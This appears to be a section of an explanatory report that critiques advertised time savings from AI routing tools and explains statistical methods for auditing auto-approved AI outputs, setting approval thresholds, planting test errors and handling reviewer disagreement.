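### Where the advertised percentages come from

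LinearB sells software that assigns reviewers to pull requests and approves some changes automatically. According to its product page, *gitStream*, code repositories that used the software for 120 days saw average falls of 61% in cycle time, 56% in pickup time and 38% in review time. The same figures appear in a LinearB slide deck, *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023), from when the software had processed only about 80,000 pull requests. The total is now over 200 million, so the percentages probably describe its earliest customers. LinearB doesn't seem to have published a study supporting them. It also advertises an 81% cut in cycle time at Syngenta, an agricultural company.

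The consultancy McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* claims productivity gains of 200% to 2,000% when AI agents do the work and people handle only exceptions, oversight and coaching. Its *The future is agentic* claims gains of 40% to 80% for each use in corporate lending. Both articles attribute the figures to the firm's own experience, not to a study. EMARKETER's *How agentic AI can help banks prevent financial crime* cites only the top of the first range, as "up to 2,000%".

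The United Nations University's *From Months to Days* describes a system that screens academic papers and sends borderline ones to experts. It reports a roughly 100-fold speed-up and cites the journal *Higher Education Research & Development* (2024) for that figure.

| Claim | What it measures | Compared with | Comparable cases? | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearB, gitStream: 61% less | Time from first commit to production | Apparently the same repositories earlier | No, pull requests became 28% smaller | No figure |
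| LinearB, Syngenta: 81% less | Time from first commit to production | The same company earlier | Doubtful, the company was growing | No figure given with the claim |
| McKinsey, financial crime: 200–2,000% more | Productivity | Unclear | Unclear | No figure given with the claim |
| McKinsey, lending: 40–80% more | Productivity | Unclear | Unclear | No figure given with the claim |
| UNU, academic papers: 100 times faster | Processing time | Apparently ordinary human review | Unclear | "Comparable" quality, no count |

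None of these figures measures the minutes a reviewer spends on an output. In a separate analysis, LinearB (2023) found that pull requests sat idle in review for five days of an average seven-day cycle. A company could therefore cut cycle time by more than half by shortening this wait, without saving its reviewers any work.

The gitStream figures also suggest that something other than routing changed. LinearB divides cycle time into coding, pickup, review and deployment. If the total fell by 61% while pickup and review fell by less, coding and deployment together must have fallen by more than 61%, though this may not hold if LinearB averaged each repository's percentages separately. Assigning reviewers can't speed up coding, but splitting work into smaller pull requests shortens the coding stage of each one. Teams may also buy such a tool when their reviews are unusually slow, and some of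 those reviews would have sped up anyway.

Syngenta's result has similar problems. LinearB says the company was growing from 150 to 400 (presumably people in software development) and had introduced an engineering metrics programme. The 81% includes the effects of everything that changed in that period.

A change in the mix of work can also hide a time saving or create a false one. LinearB reports that AI-generated pull requests wait 4.6 times as long for review as others. If they rose from 10% to 40% of all pull requests, the average wait would rise by 79% even if each type waited as long as before. A company that bought routing software during that rise might wrongly conclude that the software had failed.

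McKinsey's percentages are productivity gains, which are easy to misread as time savings. If productivity means cases handled per person, a gain of 200% cuts the time per case by 67%, and a gain of 2,000% cuts it by 95%. The lending range of 40% to 80% corresponds to cuts of 29% to 44%. McKinsey also says that one person can typically supervise 20 or more agents. If each agent did one analyst's work, that ratio alone would give a gain of 1,900%, so the 2,000% figure may be a staffing assumption rather than a measured result. A person supervising 20 agents would have 24 minutes of an eight-hour day to check each agent's work.

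In a vendor guide, *How to Build Human-in-the-Loop Oversight for Production AI Agents*, Wells (2025) recommends setting confidence thresholds at 80% to 90% and sending 10% to 15% of decisions to people, but cites no study for either. These are workload targets and don't limit errors in the 85% to 90% of decisions that people don't review. Wells also estimates that human approval adds a delay of 0.5 to 2 seconds, which is too short for a person to read much.

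Low-effort approvals are another weak basis for skipping review. LinearB argues for fast-tracking very small changes because 80% of them drew only a comment like "Looks good to me". Such a comment, like a silent approval, doesn't show that anyone checked the code.

### Experiments that can measure a saving

A company can measure the effect of routing by sending a random half of its outputs through the routing system and having people review all of the other half. Auditors then check a random sample from each half in the same way, without knowing which half an output came from. Any difference between the halves in errors or active review time is due to routing or chance.

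Waiting time is harder to measure this way because the same reviewers serve both halves. If routing saves them work, they get to outputs in the other half sooner too, which makes the saving look too small. Switching the whole queue between routing and full review on random days, as the LungIMPACT trial did with its reading order, reduces this problem, but a backlog from one day still carries over to the next.

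Assigning reviewers at random, each with a separate queue, can also show whether a lighter workload makes people more careful. The drawback is that one reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so each extra output from the same person adds less information. Statisticians divide the number of outputs by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of outputs per reviewer and r is how strongly one reviewer's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 20 reviewers, 200 outputs each and an r of 0.05, the divisor is about 11. The 4,000 outputs are then worth only about 365 independent ones, too few to detect a change in rare errors.

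A company that already auto-approves outputs can still send a random few to people. This would avoid RADAR's selection problem, because chance alone would decide which eligible changes got a reviewer. But comparing the two groups can take a lot of data. Suppose 0.1% of eligible changes cause an incident with review and 0.2% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company needs about 23,500 changes in each group. RADAR reviewed more than that on its busiest day, but a team that auto-approves 600 outputs a week would need a year and a half.

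Counting the errors that the extra reviewers find is much faster than waiting for incidents. The reviewers should work at their normal pace and not know that an output had qualified for auto-approval, or they may read it differently. This design measures what ordinary review would have caught, but not how much time routing saves or whether reviewers do better on the outputs they still review.

When a company can't randomise individual outputs, it can introduce routing to one team at a time, in random order. Suppose the first team's average turnaround falls from 10 hours to 6, while a team still waiting for the software goes from 10 hours to 8. The waiting team saw half the improvement without the software, so a vendor that advertised the full 40% drop would probably be overstating the product's effect.

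The random order matters because otherwise the keenest or most overloaded teams tend to go first. Even with a random order, the design can't separate the effect of routing from that of anything else that starts on the same day, such as training or a new rule about the size of changes. It also needs a good number of teams, since an unrelated crisis in one team out of four could outweigh any effect of routing. Once every team has switched, there is no group without routing left for comparison.

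### How many clean outputs an audit needs

A random audit estimates how many errors are among the outputs that nobody reviewed. If a share p of them are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

If an audit finds no errors in 3,000 outputs, the error rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. To establish that the rate is below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, the company needs to audit about 30,000 outputs and find no errors. At three minutes per output, these audits take 150 and 1,500 hours respectively.

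One error in the sample weakens the result considerably. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one error and 6.3 with two, so one error in 3,000 outputs shows only that the rate is below 0.16%. A good system can easily fail as a result, because even if its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one error 78% of the time.

The number of outputs in the sample matters far more than the percentage. The Prompt Deploy newsletter's *When Do I Need Human Review?* suggests checking 10% to 20% of outputs when errors are reversible and moderately costly. If there are 1,000 outputs, a 10% sample with no errors only shows that the error rate is below 3%. A 10% sample of a million outputs would be 33 times as large as needed to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

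Prompt Deploy also recommends reviewing edge cases and low-confidence outputs rather than random ones. That should find more errors per hour, but a company would still need a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate. The software vendor Future AGI makes a similar point about review queues filled by risk.

Auditors miss errors too, so careful ones are worth paying for. If auditors catch a share k of errors, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × k). For 3,000 outputs in which they found no errors, the limit is 0.125% if they catch 80% of errors and 0.73% if they catch 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands.

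### Reading more of the risky outputs

A simple random sample of auto-approved outputs consists mostly of outputs that are almost certainly fine. A company can get the same precision with less reading by grouping the outputs by risk score, sampling the risky group more heavily, and weighting each group by its true size.

| | Outputs | Sampled | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
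| Riskiest tenth | 10,000 | 3,000 | 54 | 54 ÷ 3,000 × 10,000 = 180 |
| The rest | 90,000 | 4,500 | 1 | 1 ÷ 4,500 × 90,000 = 20 |
| Total | 100,000 | 7,500 | 55 | 200 |

The estimated error rate is 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. Dividing 55 by 7,500 without the weights would give 0.73%, which is too high because the sample contains so many risky outputs. A simple random sample would need about 20,000 outputs to estimate the rate this precisely.

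The estimate depends heavily on the single error found in the safer group, which counts as 20 in the total. If the auditors had found three there, the total would be 240. The method also saves much less work when the aim is to prove that almost nothing is wrong. Even if the auditors had found no errors in the 4,500 safer outputs they audited, the upper limit for that group would be 0.067%, or 60 errors, and they could lower it only by reading more outputs.

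### Setting a threshold from an error limit

A company can also set the error rate it will accept and use it to calculate a threshold for auto-approval. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general method for keeping an existing policy except in the riskiest cases, where a safer one replaces it. For routing, the existing policy could be auto-approval and the safer one human review.

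The company first needs n outputs with known correct answers, separate from those it used to train the risk score. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors that would have been auto-approved. It then chooses the most lenient threshold for which

(errors + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit

Here is an example with 4,999 outputs and a limit of 0.1%.

| Auto-approve up to this risk score | Outputs approved | Errors among them | (errors + 1) ÷ 5,000 |
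|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 2% | 3,000 | 4 | 0.10% |
| 3% | 3,500 | 7 | 0.16% |

The company would choose 2%. The extra 1 in the formula is a safety margin for the next, unseen output. Because of it, a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 labelled outputs. With fewer, the rule fails even when no errors get through.

The limit applies to all outputs, including the ones people review. The error rate is higher among the 3,000 auto-approved outputs, at about 0.13%. The limit is also an average over the many samples the company might have drawn, so a particular threshold can turn out worse. With four errors in about 5,000 outputs, the true rate could be as high as 0.18% at 95% confidence. A company that wants 95% confidence should set the threshold and then audit a fresh sample.

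One of the two conditions for Joshi and colleagues' guarantee is that the safer policy never fails, which for routing means that reviewers catch every error. They also prove a weaker version for a safer policy that sometimes fails. This version allows a small excess over the limit, which shrinks as the sample grows, but it requires the safer policy's error rate to stay below the limit when the policy is applied to everything. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, reviewers who checked everything still let 10 errors through, so no threshold could meet a limit below 1%.

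The other condition is that future outputs come from the same mix as the labelled ones. A new AI model, a reworded prompt or a new group of customers can suddenly change that mix, and so can people who learn which posts or payments get through. The risk scores will look the same as before, and the method will not detect the change.

A continuing random audit can detect a rise in the error rate, but slowly. Suppose a team auto-approves 600 outputs a week and audits 30 of them, and a model update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 1%. The auditors will take more than three weeks on average to find the first error, and will need ten weeks for a 95% chance of finding one. In those ten weeks, about 60 errors will have gone out. After a model update, it is safer to go back to reviewing most outputs until a fresh labelled sample supports a threshold for auto-approval.

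### Planting errors to test reviewers

A company can use random audits to measure what gets past the whole system and planted errors to measure what gets past the reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest planting both invented failures and past cases that nearly went wrong. For the past cases, someone first works out the right answer with enough time and resources, and the company then compares it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The gap shows how much reviewers miss because of their working conditions.

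In the earlier example, reviewers found 36 errors among the 400 outputs they received. Suppose the team also planted 50 errors and reviewers caught 40 of them, or 80%. If reviewers caught real errors at the same rate, the outputs contained about 45 real errors and reviewers missed about nine. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so reviewers may have missed anywhere from about four to 18 real errors.

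This calculation works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Invented errors are often more obvious, which makes reviewers look better than they are. Planting also makes errors more common, and reviewers miss fewer errors when errors are common. A team can limit that effect by planting a few each week over several months. Replayed cases should be more realistic than invented ones, but reviewers may remember them.

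Planting errors in the review queue doesn't test whether the risk score would have sent them there. To test that as well, a team can plant errors before the scoring step and count how many get auto-approved. It then needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors before they reach a customer or a live system.

Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, which may keep their skills and attention from fading. Their framework is guidance and doesn't test any of these measures.

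### When reviewers disagree about what an error is

All these methods need someone to decide which outputs are wrong, and Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) show in *From Days to Minutes* that those decisions can be unreliable. They tested an AI agent that sorts blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients at home into four levels, from "emergency" (contact the patient within an hour) to "not an issue". Six clinicians also sorted the readings, with 500 of the readings each sorted by three clinicians.

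One clinician classed 0.8% of readings as emergencies, while another classed 16.0% as emergencies. On average, two clinicians chose the same level for 59.7% of readings, and all three agreed on 42.8%. When they saw 20 of their own readings again, they repeated 55% to 95% of their earlier answers, depending on the clinician. Their median times were only 7 to 28 seconds per reading, so more careful clinicians might have agreed more often.

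The paper's main comparison uses these judgments as the correct answers. It scores each clinician against the two colleagues who sorted the same reading, and excludes readings on which those two disagreed. By this measure, the agent identified 97.5% of emergencies and the clinicians 60.0%. But the agent also called 12.6% of all readings emergencies, more than twice the share that a majority of clinicians labeled that way, and labeling more readings as emergencies means missing fewer real ones.

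Some of the clinicians' misses were also differences in labelling. One nurse practitioner identified only 1 of 8 emergencies but 20 of the 21 readings that needed action within a day, including the emergencies. The nurse must therefore have labelled at least six of the seven missed emergencies "urgent", the next level down. That could still matter for a patient who needed a call within the hour, but it is very different from ignoring the reading. The same nurse identified 95% of the readings needing action, compared with the agent's 90.9%, although Kim and colleagues write that the agent outperformed every clinician on both measures.

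Two other physicians then re-examined the 17 cases that the agent had rated furthest above the clinicians' majority. One found the majority's rating too low in 15 cases and the other in 16, but both could read the agent's full reasoning first, which may have persuaded them. They chose a level at least as high as the agent's in only 7 and 11 cases. Nobody re-examined the 38 readings that the agent had rated lower than the majority did, where it might have missed a sick patient. Most of the researchers work for the company that built the agent.

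The study doesn't show a time saving either. The agent took a median of 94.5 seconds per reading, longer than any of the clinicians took, but it collected the patient's records itself while the clinicians got a prepared summary. Kim and colleagues say the times aren't comparable.

Disagreement on this scale would make an audit for rare errors unreliable. Suppose auditors wrongly mark 1% of sound outputs as errors. In a sample of 3,000 with a true error rate of 0.1%, they would report about 30 false errors along with the three real ones. Having a second person check every marked output would remove most of the false errors with little extra work. It wouldn't catch errors the first auditor missed, so a few unmarked outputs need a second reading too.

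The two auditors should work separately and without seeing the AI's assessment. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire*, which describes a mathematical model of academic peer review, warns that reviewers who rely on the same AI assessment may make more similar judgments. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right. Where possible, auditors can also check their decisions against later events, such as a patient's admission to hospital or a customer's successful complaint.
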